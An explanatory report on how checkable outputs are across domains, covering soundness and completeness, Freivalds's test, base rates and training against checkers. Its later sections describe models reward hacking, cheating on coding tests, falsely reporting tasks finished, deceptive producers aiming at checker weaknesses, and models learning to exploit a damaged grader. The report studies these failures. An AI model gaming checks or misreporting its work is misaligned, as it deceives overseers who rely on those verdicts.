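# Dimensions for grading how verifiable a domain's outputs are

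## What it means to grade a domain by how checkable its outputs are

Verifiability is how easily and certainly someone can tell whether a finished piece of work is good. It varies greatly between kinds of work. A computer can often confirm a formal mathematical proof in seconds, but no one can fully check a forecast about 2036 until then. Verifiability strongly interests AI researchers, partly because current methods for training AI systems work best where a program can grade the answers, and partly because people increasingly have to decide how far to trust work done by AI.

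Every check involves a producer, the person or system that makes the output, and a checker, which may be a program, a procedure, an expert or a committee. The checker examines the output and returns a verdict of accept or reject. The wanted property is what the user needs to be true of the output. The checked property is what the checker tests, which often differs from the wanted property and may be narrower.

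A grade for checkability applies to a combination of the type of output, the property we want it to have, the checker available and the producer. Changing any of these can change the grade, so calling a whole field easy to check, like mathematics, or hard to check, like politics, is shorthand.

### One file, several grades

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks every inference in a Lean file. If the goal is a valid proof, few outputs of any kind are easier to check. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that the kernel shows only that the given proof establishes the given statement. The statement may rest on an assumption that nothing can satisfy, from which anything follows. Someone who knows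 the mathematics therefore has to read the statement to check its meaning.

The user may instead want a theorem that is worth having. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) counts a result as interesting when working mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals, so a true theorem about structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics can fall short. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a sceptical essay on automated proof, questions the use of even a flawless proof if nobody can read it. The kernel can't check for either quality, but other checks may help. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) examined theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and found that a combination of features, all visible as soon as a theorem has a proof, predicts fairly well which theorems evaluators single out. No single feature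 did as well. This kind of prediction can serve as a check, though a much weaker one than the kernel's.

A domain's grade also depends on the tools available for checking. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), points out that anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem at a glance, and that a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading code line by line. In both cases the task stays the same, but someone has made the output easier to check by preparing the answer key or tests beforehand.

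The grade also depends on who produced the output, even when the kind of output and the review are the same. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines reviewing an employee's code with a process that catches innocent mistakes but would miss bugs the employee was trying to hide. The producer matters in Lean too. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) complained that there is "no clear notion of 'correctness' in Lean" for adversarial situations, giving a crank's proof and an AI's proof as examples.

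### Six running examples

These six outputs cover most of the range from formal proof to open judgment.

- A mathematician or an AI system writes a formal proof in Lean, and the kernel accepts or rejects it. The user wants a true theorem that means what it appears to mean.
- A programmer or an AI coding agent submits a software patch, a change to an existing program, and a suite of tests runs the changed program on chosen inputs. The program's maintainers want more than passing tests, and *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on testing AI agents, treats their willingness to merge the patch as a gold standard.
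- A doctor asks a clinical question, such as whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a certain painkiller, and receives a written answer. In healthcare, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), checking mostly means that experts, or a language model in their place, score the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria.
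- A psychologist publishes an empirical research claim, say that a short writing exercise raises exam marks. A reader can check the arithmetic in an afternoon, but it takes new experiments to show whether the effect is real.
- A forecaster puts a 30% probability on some event's happening within ten years. Anybody can look up the outcome when the time comes, though one outcome is weak evidence on whether 30% was the right number.
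- An adviser makes a policy recommendation, for instance that a city charge drivers to enter its centre. Even if the city follows the advice, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and residents may disagree about which results count as success.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the measured evidence about checkers comes from training language models by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, replaced that second model with a fixed checking function and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On a maths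 problem, the function compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a set reward if the two match and nothing if they don't.

The checking function can be almost any program that returns a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic maths software, proof checkers such as Lean, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and the win or loss at the end of a game. The method spread quickly, and by the end of 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was calling it the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that Willison (2025) excerpted.

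Training against a fixed function is attractive because the function has no learned judgments for the model to exploit. The *Guide* names only one remaining way to fail, which is that the model finds answers that pass the check without being correct, for example by exploiting weak test cases. This is a big exception because the training selects for outputs that pass, whether or not they are good. Over a great many attempts, the model is likely to find any exploitable gap between the property being checked and the property wanted. The method therefore provides a lot of evidence on how checkers fail.

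Most of the evidence, though, comes from maths and code, because good automatic checkers already existed there. It is therefore much less useful for the road charge or the ten-year forecast. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the method applies only where someone can check outputs objectively, and that even there the rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality.

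### The published lists

Wei starts from the gap between the cost of solving a task and the cost of checking a solution, and proposes a "verifier's law". The more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will end up solving every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei then breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
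2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions by how good they are, and does not just pass or fail them.

Wei reasons that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with a lot of signal in each. Wei's evidence is that virtually all popular AI benchmarks (standard test sets) of the previous decade had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed.

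This evidence is weaker than it looks because people build benchmarks out of tasks they can grade. *benchmarking real work* criticizes tests of software agents for this, since tasks that are hard to grade never get into the benchmark and so can't show up as successes or failures. A fair test of the law would need tasks that are hard to verify and a reliable way to tell whether AI had done them, which is nearly a contradiction. The closest substitute is to compare a model with human judges. Anthropic did this for research judgment by asking models which of two proposals was better. Its Fable 5 model agreed with the human labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and Anthropic's estimate of 77% for its own researchers. That fits the law, but it is one result, and Anthropic expects future models could close the gap.

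Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, makes a similar prediction from the history of computing. He argues that the jobs most exposed to computers in the 1980s were those that someone could specify as a rote procedure, such as bookkeeping. For AI that learns by practice, he looks instead at whether someone can verify the result. He says the environment in which a model practises must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each one. AI progresses fast in maths and code, which meet all three conditions, and more slowly in creative and strategic work.

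The two lists partly overlap. Karpathy's "efficient" covers Wei's speed and scale, but Wei has no counterpart to "resettable", which matters a great deal in a domain like city traffic, where it is impossible to restore the starting conditions and try again. Karpathy requires an automated score but doesn't address how much the score verifies, which can be very little. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) audited 940 features it had classed as verifiable, after two reviewers objected that "checkable via code" is not the same as verifiable. Only 17 certified a stated property by a deterministic procedure, and all 17 were tests run on software patches. Of the rest, 918 picked up surface features.

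Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks in a November 2024 post, *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. As *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) presents it, a crisp task has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a mathematical result. On a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper also distinguishes fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. A fuzzy task can therefore still be easy to check. For example, almost everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it one.

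A task can also be hard to check without being vague. *benchmarking real work* calls anything hard to evaluate "fuzzy" and gives two causes: the goal is unclear, or the goal is clear but nobody can easily tell whether the output meets it. A ten-year forecast is an example of the second, since its criterion is clear. Carlsmith sorts research into three groups: "number-go-up" work, which has a crisp metric; "normal science", which can rely on experiments or proofs; and "conceptual research", where people can mostly only think hard. He puts futurism in the conceptual group.

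Leike's labels also don't fit whole domains well. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after a good part of a year researching them, and suggests that fuzzy parts of research such as taste may become a bottleneck. A reader replied that the fuzzy parts aren't separate from the rest of the work, since an agent writing a codebase makes dozens of judgment calls about what to plot and which patterns to flag. That seems right, and is another reason to grade a particular output for a particular property.

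Another scheme, from *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), grades tasks by disagreement about the answer and divides them into fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable. The paper proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate where people irreducibly disagree. A task counts as fully verifiable if the question determines the answer, even if working that answer out is computationally intractable, so some tasks in this class may be impossible to check in practice.

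Wei and Karpathy built their lists to predict what AI can be trained to do, and the lists omit things that matter to someone deciding whether to rely on an output. Neither list covers what happens when a hostile producer tries to get a bad output accepted, or coverage, which is how much of the wanted property the check captures. Wei's "low noise" comes closest to coverage, but a verdict can track quality well over ordinary outputs and badly over outputs that training has selected for acceptance. In a case reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the training rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training, even when the judges were strong. The lists also omit who may run the check. A company training a model owns the checker and the answer key, while a patient or a journal's reader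 usually has neither.

### Judging the output or judging the process

Another way to decide whether to trust a piece of work is to look at where it came from. Carlsmith describes a process P that produces an output O, and someone who wants to know whether O has property X. Output-focused evaluation examines O, while process-focused evaluation examines P. For example, someone evaluating a string theory textbook could work through its claims (output-focused) or look at the professors' reputations and the peer review (process-focused).

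Most real judgments mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

The dimensions below grade how well outputs can be checked by examining the outputs themselves. Evidence about how an output was produced is often a better guide when the output is hard to judge, and Carlsmith expects people to rely on it more as output-focused methods weaken. But a producer's good reputation does not make the work itself easier to check. The process still matters in one respect, because how much a verdict is worth depends on how hard the producer was trying to obtain it.

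Whether these dimensions put domains in a single order is a separate question from what each one measures:

- Soundness: the checker does not accept outputs that lack the checked property.
- Completeness: the checker does not reject outputs that have the checked property.
- Resistance to an optimizing producer: soundness survives when training, selection or motive pushes the producer towards acceptance.
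- Coverage: how much of the wanted property the checked property captures.
- Checking cost: the labour, computing and money that one check consumes, set against the cost of producing the output.
- Feedback delay: the time between the output and a trustworthy verdict, however cheap the check.
- Public verifiability: anyone can run the check without special access, secret information or trust in the producer.
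- Local checks: the checker can work through the output one small part at a time.
- Rater agreement: how often competent judges, working separately, reach the same verdict.

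## Soundness and completeness: two different ways a checker can fail

A checker can fail by accepting a bad output or by rejecting a good one, where "good" means only that the output has the property being checked. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. The first rate is zero for a perfectly sound checker, and the second is zero for a perfectly complete one.

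Suppose a journal receives 100 correct papers and 400 flawed ones, and its referees pass 90 of the correct papers and 20 of the flawed ones. Their false rejection rate is 10% and their false acceptance rate is 5%. Neither rate means much without the other, because accepting every paper would bring the first to zero and rejecting every paper would bring the second to zero. Overall accuracy doesn't fix this, since referees who rejected all 500 papers would be right 80% of the time.

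### The definitions in proof systems

Theoretical computer science has exact versions of both terms, for a setting in which a prover (the producer) tries to convince a verifier (the checker) that some claim is true. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, starts with ordinary written proofs, where the verifier is a fixed algorithm that reads a claim and a purported proof:

- Completeness: every true claim has a proof that the verifier accepts.
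- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects every purported proof of it.
- Efficiency: the verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, loosened this by letting the verifier toss coins and question the prover over several rounds. László Babai independently proposed a similar system, which Babai and Moran (1988) describe as a game between King Arthur, the verifier, and the wizard Merlin, a prover Arthur does not trust. The main difference is that Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, while the verifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' system can keep its tosses secret.

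The verdict now depends partly on chance, so the definitions need probabilities. In their usual form:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

One of Vadhan's examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The prover claims that two graphs differ, meaning no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same graph under different labels, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the verifier picked, so any prover can only guess.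 A true claim therefore always passes, while a false one passes one round half the time and two rounds a quarter of the time, which is below the 1/3 threshold.

The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, because the verifier can reduce the chance of error by running the whole protocol many times with fresh coin flips and going with the majority. With 101 runs, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand. Goldwasser and colleagues originally required that, for long enough claims, the chance of error fall below one over any fixed power of the claim's length.

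These definitions differ from plain error rates in two ways. First, the bounds hold for every claim and every strategy the prover might use, not just on average over typical outputs. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin flips. Second, completeness is weaker than a false rejection rate of zero. It guarantees that a true claim has some proof that passes, but a poor argument for a true claim can still fail. For example, Lean's kernel rejects a file with a missing step even if the theorem is true and any mathematician could fill the gap.

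### Other uses of the same words

People who build fault-finding tools often swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". For them the claim under test is "there is a fault here", so a sound tool reports only real faults and a complete tool reports all of them. A slide from *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP (a library of problems for testing automatic theorem provers), defines the terms this way. A bug-finder that is sound in this sense never rejects a good program, which makes it complete in the proof-system sense.

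The slide also shows how easily the two conventions get mixed. It describes a verifier that passes each step of a derivation to a trusted prover. If the prover is incomplete, it will fail to prove some valid steps, and the verifier will report faults that aren't there. The slide therefore lists an incomplete trusted system as the cause of an unsound verifier, using "incomplete" in the logician's sense and "unsound" in the bug-finder's.

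*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a proposal for classifying checkers of language-model reasoning, uses "completeness" in a third sense, to mean that no case is missing. If a model solves x³ = x and lists the solutions 0 and 1, substituting each into the equation confirms both but doesn't reveal that −1 is missing. Yin calls this the completeness blind spot. In proof-system terms it is a failure of soundness, because substitution soundly checks that every listed value is a solution but not that the list contains every solution. From here on, "soundness" and "completeness" have their proof-system senses.

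### Freivalds's test, worked through

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. A matrix is a square grid of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. Someone supplies A, B and a third matrix C, and claims that AB = C. The checker does the following:

1. Toss a fair coin n times to get a random list r of zeros and ones.
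2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept if A(Br) = Cr, and reject otherwise.

Each step multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, which takes about n² operations, and the checker never multiplies two matrices together.

If AB = C, then A(Br) = Cr for every r, so with exact arithmetic the test never rejects a correct product. It accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, as Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove in the lecture notes *CSE525*. Let D = AB − C. The test accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. If the product is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Suppose the checker tosses the coin for position j of r last. The other coins have already fixed the rest of the sum in row i at some number s, so the i-th entry of Dr is s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. Because d is nonzero, at most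 one of these is zero, so at least one of the two outcomes makes the test reject.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correct product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but the claimed product C has a 5 in place of the 4. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (3, 7), so the checker accepts the wrong product. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (2, 4) and Cr is (2, 5), so the checker rejects it. Two of the four possible values of r expose the error.

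If the checker repeats the test k times with fresh coin flips and accepts only when every round passes, it accepts a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to k.

Spot-checking is much weaker than Freivalds's test. If a 1,000 by 1,000 product has one wrong entry, recomputing a random entry will find it one time in a million. One round of Freivalds's test will find it half the time, because multiplying by the random vector r combines all the errors in a row into one number. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the time needed for spot-checking rises towards n³ as errors become rarer, while Freivalds's test stays at about n².

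Computing the product is harder than this. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4, so the best possible methods take roughly n^2.25 operations. The coin tosses seem to be essential to the saving. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026), from the same month, reports that for matrices of real numbers, checking a product without coin tosses has the same exponent as computing it.

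Freivalds's test is a one-sided checker. A rejection proves that the product is wrong, but an acceptance is only strong evidence that it is right. Babai and Moran illustrate how strong such evidence can be with the similar case of a 300-digit number that has passed 1,000 independent primality tests. A number that wasn't prime would pass them all with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, far less than the chance of several hardware failures at once. They consider the conclusion that the number is prime much safer than some widely accepted theorems with very long proofs.

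### When repetition stops helping

The 2⁻ᵏ bound depends on each round being an independent chance to catch the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses Freivalds's test as a worked example of checking a language model's answer. Its conditions are that all three matrices are fixed before the review starts and that the checker draws a fresh r in every round. If the checker in the small case above used r = (1, 0) in all twenty rounds, the wrong product would pass every time.

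Most checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes rather than make new ones at random. A test suite with no empty input will pass a program that crashes on empty inputs, however often it is run. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of bad outputs. The first has an independent 10% chance of missing any bad output on each run, so requiring an output to pass three runs cuts the false acceptance rate to 0.1%. The second misses the same 10% of bad outputs every time, so its rate is still 10% after a thousand runs. Measuring their average rates on a single run can't distinguish them. Asking a language model to grade the same answer many times probably falls somewhere in between, since some of its mistakes vary from run to run and others are consistent.

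Repetition can also make completeness worse. Requiring a pass in every round is safe with Freivalds's test because it never rejects a correct product. But if a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs at random on each run, requiring twenty passes in a row would reject 64% of them. A majority vote avoids this, but only for outputs the checker is more likely than not to judge correctly. This is why the proof-system definitions set their thresholds for each claim separately. A checker that is right two thirds of the time on average may be wrong every time about a third of the claims, and voting won't help with those.

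### Rice's theorem and "don't know"

No algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it sorts every list correctly. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that this is true of any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

For any program Q, we can build a program P that runs Q, discards the result, and then sorts the user's list. If Q runs forever, P never reaches the sorting step, so P sorts every list correctly exactly when Q stops. A perfect checker for sorting programs could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

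So a checker that gives a yes or no for every program must accept some program that lacks the property or reject some program that has it. Designers can usually choose which mistake it makes. Type checkers in many programming languages reject some programs that would run without trouble, so that they can rule out certain errors in the programs they accept. A test suite with correct tests never rejects a correct program but accepts many faulty ones.

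The theorem doesn't establish how often these errors happen, and a checker may do very well on the programs people actually write. It also doesn't rule out checking a proof, supplied by the programmer, that the program sorts correctly. This is easier because the checker only has to confirm the proof, not determine whether the program is correct without one.

A checker can also be allowed a third verdict, "don't know". It can then be right about every program on which it gives a definite answer. But a checker that always abstains makes no mistakes and is useless, so describing a checker's quality requires its abstention rate as well as its rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The user also has to decide what to do with the undecided outputs, since rejecting them all causes some false rejections and accepting them all causes some false acceptances.

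Yin thinks that how a checker abstains shows what it can guarantee more quickly than any benchmark score does. Formal systems can return an explicit "could not formalize this", whereas a language model checking its own answer tends to be confidently wrong. Yin is judging from experience, but the general point seems right. A checker with only two verdicts has to either accept or reject doubtful cases, and users should find out which it does.

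### Why rare successes need a sounder checker

Someone who relies on an accepted output mostly wants to know how likely it is to be good. That likelihood depends on the base rate, which is the share of all checked outputs that are good, as well as on the false acceptance rate.

If a checker accepts 2% of bad outputs and never rejects a good one, the share of its accepted outputs that are correct depends on how many of the outputs it receives are correct. If 5% of 10,000 outputs are correct, it accepts all 500 correct ones and 190 of the 9,500 bad ones, so 72% of the accepted outputs are correct. If only 0.1% are correct, the same checker accepts all 10 correct outputs and about 200 bad ones, so less than 5% of the accepted outputs are correct.

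In general, if b is the base rate, α the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate, then:

share of accepted outputs that are correct = b(1 − β) / [b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α]

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by (1 − β)/α, which here is 1/0.02, or 50. Odds of 1 to 19 become 50 to 19. Odds of 1 to 999 become 50 to 999, so the output is still probably wrong.

Low base rates are normal when a producer makes thousands of attempts at a hard problem and the checker has to pick out the one that worked. Harder problems need sounder checkers because a smaller share of the attempts is right. If only 0.1% of claimed products were right, about 99.9% of those accepted by twenty rounds of Freivalds's test would be right. With a check that had a 2% false acceptance rate, most of the accepted products would be wrong.

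### One-sided checkers, measured

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) measured how far real checks fall short in this way. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, attempted problems in programming, logic and mathematics, and the researchers compared the verdicts of a check that takes little compute with those of a more reliable one.

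For programming, the quick check was the few public tests supplied with each problem, and the reference was a larger suite that also included hidden tests. For logic puzzles, a program checked that the answer had the right format and used only allowed values, but did not test the answer against the clues. For olympiad mathematics, the model that wrote the solution checked it for errors. Each cell gives the 4B model's figure, then the 8B model's.

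| Cheap check | Problem set | Accepted outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | CodeContests | 20.7%, 19.7% | 91.3%, 91.4% |
| Public tests | LiveCodeBench | 24.0%, 25.9% | 89.2%, 88.0% |
| Public tests | TACO | 64.5%, 66.8% | 87.9%, 82.5% |
| Format and allowed values | ZebraLogic | 73.0%, 77.5% | 34.8%, 56.2% |
| Model checks itself | OlympiadBench | 46.3%, 44.4% | 12.5%, 8.8% |

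Rejections were far more reliable. For the tests and the logic check, they were right 100% of the time, but the setup guaranteed this, since an output that fails a public test also fails the larger suite containing it. The self-check had no such guarantee, yet its rejections were right about 96% of the time for the smaller model and 97% for the larger. The figures for code are probably somewhat too high, because correctness was itself judged by a test suite. On CodeContests, that suite averaged only 12 tests per problem, so some programs counted as correct may also have had bugs.

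The public tests for CodeContests and TACO both caught about nine in ten wrong programs, yet for the 4B model the share of accepted programs that were wrong was three times as high on TACO. The published figures imply that about 25% of the model's attempts were correct on CodeContests, compared with about 6% on TACO. Most of the difference comes from this base rate, which reflects how hard the problems were for the model, and little comes from the tests.

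The self-check caught so little partly because Xu and colleagues told the model to accept a solution whenever a suspected problem was ambiguous. They wanted rejections they could trust, but as a result, an acceptance is almost no evidence that a solution is correct. By the same backwards calculation, about half of the 4B model's olympiad solutions were wrong before any check, and 46% of the accepted ones were still wrong.

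One response to a one-sided checker is to use only its reliable verdicts. Standard training rewards every accepted output, including the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues instead trained the models only to avoid rejected outputs, and treated accepted ones as unlabelled. After training the 4B model on CodeContests, they tested it on three other sets of programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. With their method, the model solved 29.5% on average, compared with 23.3% after standard training and 23.7% with no extra training. On OlympiadBench the method did about as well as standard training, presumably because a check that catches a tenth of the errors leaves few rejections to learn from.

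### Domains that swap places

Which of two domains is easier to check can depend on which error the user cares about. Someone who has to rely on a single accepted output from the 4B model would be better off with an olympiad solution than a TACO program, since 46% of the accepted solutions were wrong, compared with 64% of the accepted programs. But the programs would be much better for someone who wants to filter wrong answers out of a large pool, because the tests caught 88% of the wrong programs, while the self-check caught only 12% of the wrong solutions. The accepted solutions were wrong less often only because the model was better at the olympiad problems.

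Differences in the checkers themselves can also reverse the order. Suppose a psychologist's repeat of an experiment has a 5% chance of appearing to confirm an effect that doesn't exist and a 50% chance of missing one that does. These figures are hypothetical but plausible for a small study. The public tests on TACO passed about 12% of the 4B model's wrong programs and failed none of the correct ones, so the repeated experiment is sounder but much less complete. That makes it the better check for a reader who wants to avoid believing false claims, but a risky one for a funder who doesn't want to abandon a real effect.

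Formal proofs also rank above software patches when the checker accepts and below them when it rejects, if the question is whether the theorem is true and whether the patch works. When the kernel accepts a Lean file, the stated theorem follows from its assumptions. Passing an ordinary test suite is much weaker evidence that a patch works. When the kernel rejects the file, the theorem may still be true and just need a better proof. A patch that fails a correct test definitely has a bug, and the programmer often gets the input that triggers it.

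## Average accuracy and worst-case soundness against an optimizing producer

The public tests on CodeContests caught about nine in ten of the wrong programs that two small models happened to write. That figure depends on the models as well as the tests. A producer that had learned what the tests cover could write wrong programs that nearly always pass the same tests.

### The average and the maximum

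A checker's false acceptance rate can therefore mean two different things:

- Average false acceptance is the probability that the checker accepts a bad output drawn at random from a fixed source, such as one model answering one set of problems.
- Worst-case false acceptance is the highest probability of acceptance that any bad output has, out of everything a producer could submit.

A checker has worst-case soundness if the highest probability that any bad output passes is zero or very small. If the checker uses no randomness, this probability is either 0 or 1, because a single bad output that passes makes it 1. For one round of Freivalds's test, it is 1/2, but it rises to 1 if the producer sees the random list before supplying its matrix.

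Soundness in a proof system is a worst-case guarantee. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with protocols that keep the worst-case probability of false acceptance below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. At that rate, a pass is meaningful evidence even if nobody watched how the agent got its answer.

Even a weak worst-case guarantee can be useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and the organizer checks 20 of them at random, the check will catch any schedule with a conflict at least 10% of the time, whoever wrote it. An organizer who always checks the 20 requirements that people most often break might catch 90% of ordinary bad schedules, but would catch none from a producer that knew which 20 they were.

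The same thing can happen to a checker that looks excellent on average. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, always the same 1%. If a model that is right half the time submits 1,000 answers, the checker accepts the 500 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 99% of what it accepts is right.

Now suppose the producer can't solve the problem, but can keep drawing new answers from the same pool of wrong ones. It has a 63% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 100 tries and a 99% chance within 500. If it also works out what the 1% of wrong answers that the checker accepts have in common, it can submit only answers of that kind, and the checker will accept all of them. Acceptance, which used to multiply the odds that an answer was right by 100, then leaves those odds unchanged. Anyone who repeated the original audit would still measure a false acceptance rate of 1%.

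### Retrying, training and deceiving

An optimizing producer is one that someone has selected or trained to get its output accepted, or that wants its output accepted, whether or not the output is good. These cases put different amounts of pressure on a checker.

The mildest form of optimization is to keep making random attempts until one passes, which changes neither the producer nor the checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that resampling can't lower the checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer, and that this chance limits accuracy however much computing power the producer has. On two sets of programming problems whose tests had limited coverage, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they penalized wrong answers that passed.

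Because of the base rate, selection does most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and a fraction ε of wrong ones, and about one attempt in N passes. Then a formula in Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, gives:

share of accepted solutions that are wrong = (N − 1)ε / (1 − ε)

If 1% of wrong solutions are accepted (ε = 1%), about 9% of accepted solutions are wrong when one attempt in 10 passes, and about half are wrong when one in 50 passes. When only one in 100 passes, all accepted solutions are wrong, because false acceptances alone would produce that many passes.

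Rao and colleagues also asked human experts to re-mark solutions to maths problems that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get a solution accepted, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two language models that re-marked the solutions also found more errors on the harder problems, but at best about half as many as the experts, so an audit that relied on either model would have underestimated the error rate.

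Training against the checker also changes what the model produces. Each round makes accepted outputs more common, so a type of wrong answer that the checker accepts can grow from 1% of the model's attempts to nearly all of them. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the checker or intend to exploit it.

A deceptive producer uses its understanding of the checker to target weak spots. It may succeed on the first try, leaving no rejected attempts to raise suspicion. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from the effects of training. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this kind of behavior from scheming, which they define as covertly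 and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

A user needs to work out which of these producers they are dealing with unless they have worst-case soundness, which covers all of them.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the clearest experiment on the effects of training against an imperfect checker. They took a task with a perfect checker, damaged the checker in various ways, and trained models against the damaged versions. They used the original checker to track the models' real performance throughout.

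The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, both small and open. At each of 500 training steps, the model made four attempts at each of 64 problems, and the algorithm reinforced attempts that scored better than the others on the same problem. Both models started at around 20% accuracy.

Egashira and colleagues compared two kinds of checker error. Random errors flip the verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the output. Systematic errors depend on the output, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them. For example, one damaged checker accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, and others accepted anything that contained a particular word.

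After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new problems. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct.

| Error in the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
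| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything naming a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The paper sorts the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up at about the same level. Random errors mostly had this effect, though OLMo's loss of 13.5 points when the checker rejected half its right answers is large for a delay. Systematic rejections also caused delays, because the model could learn to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

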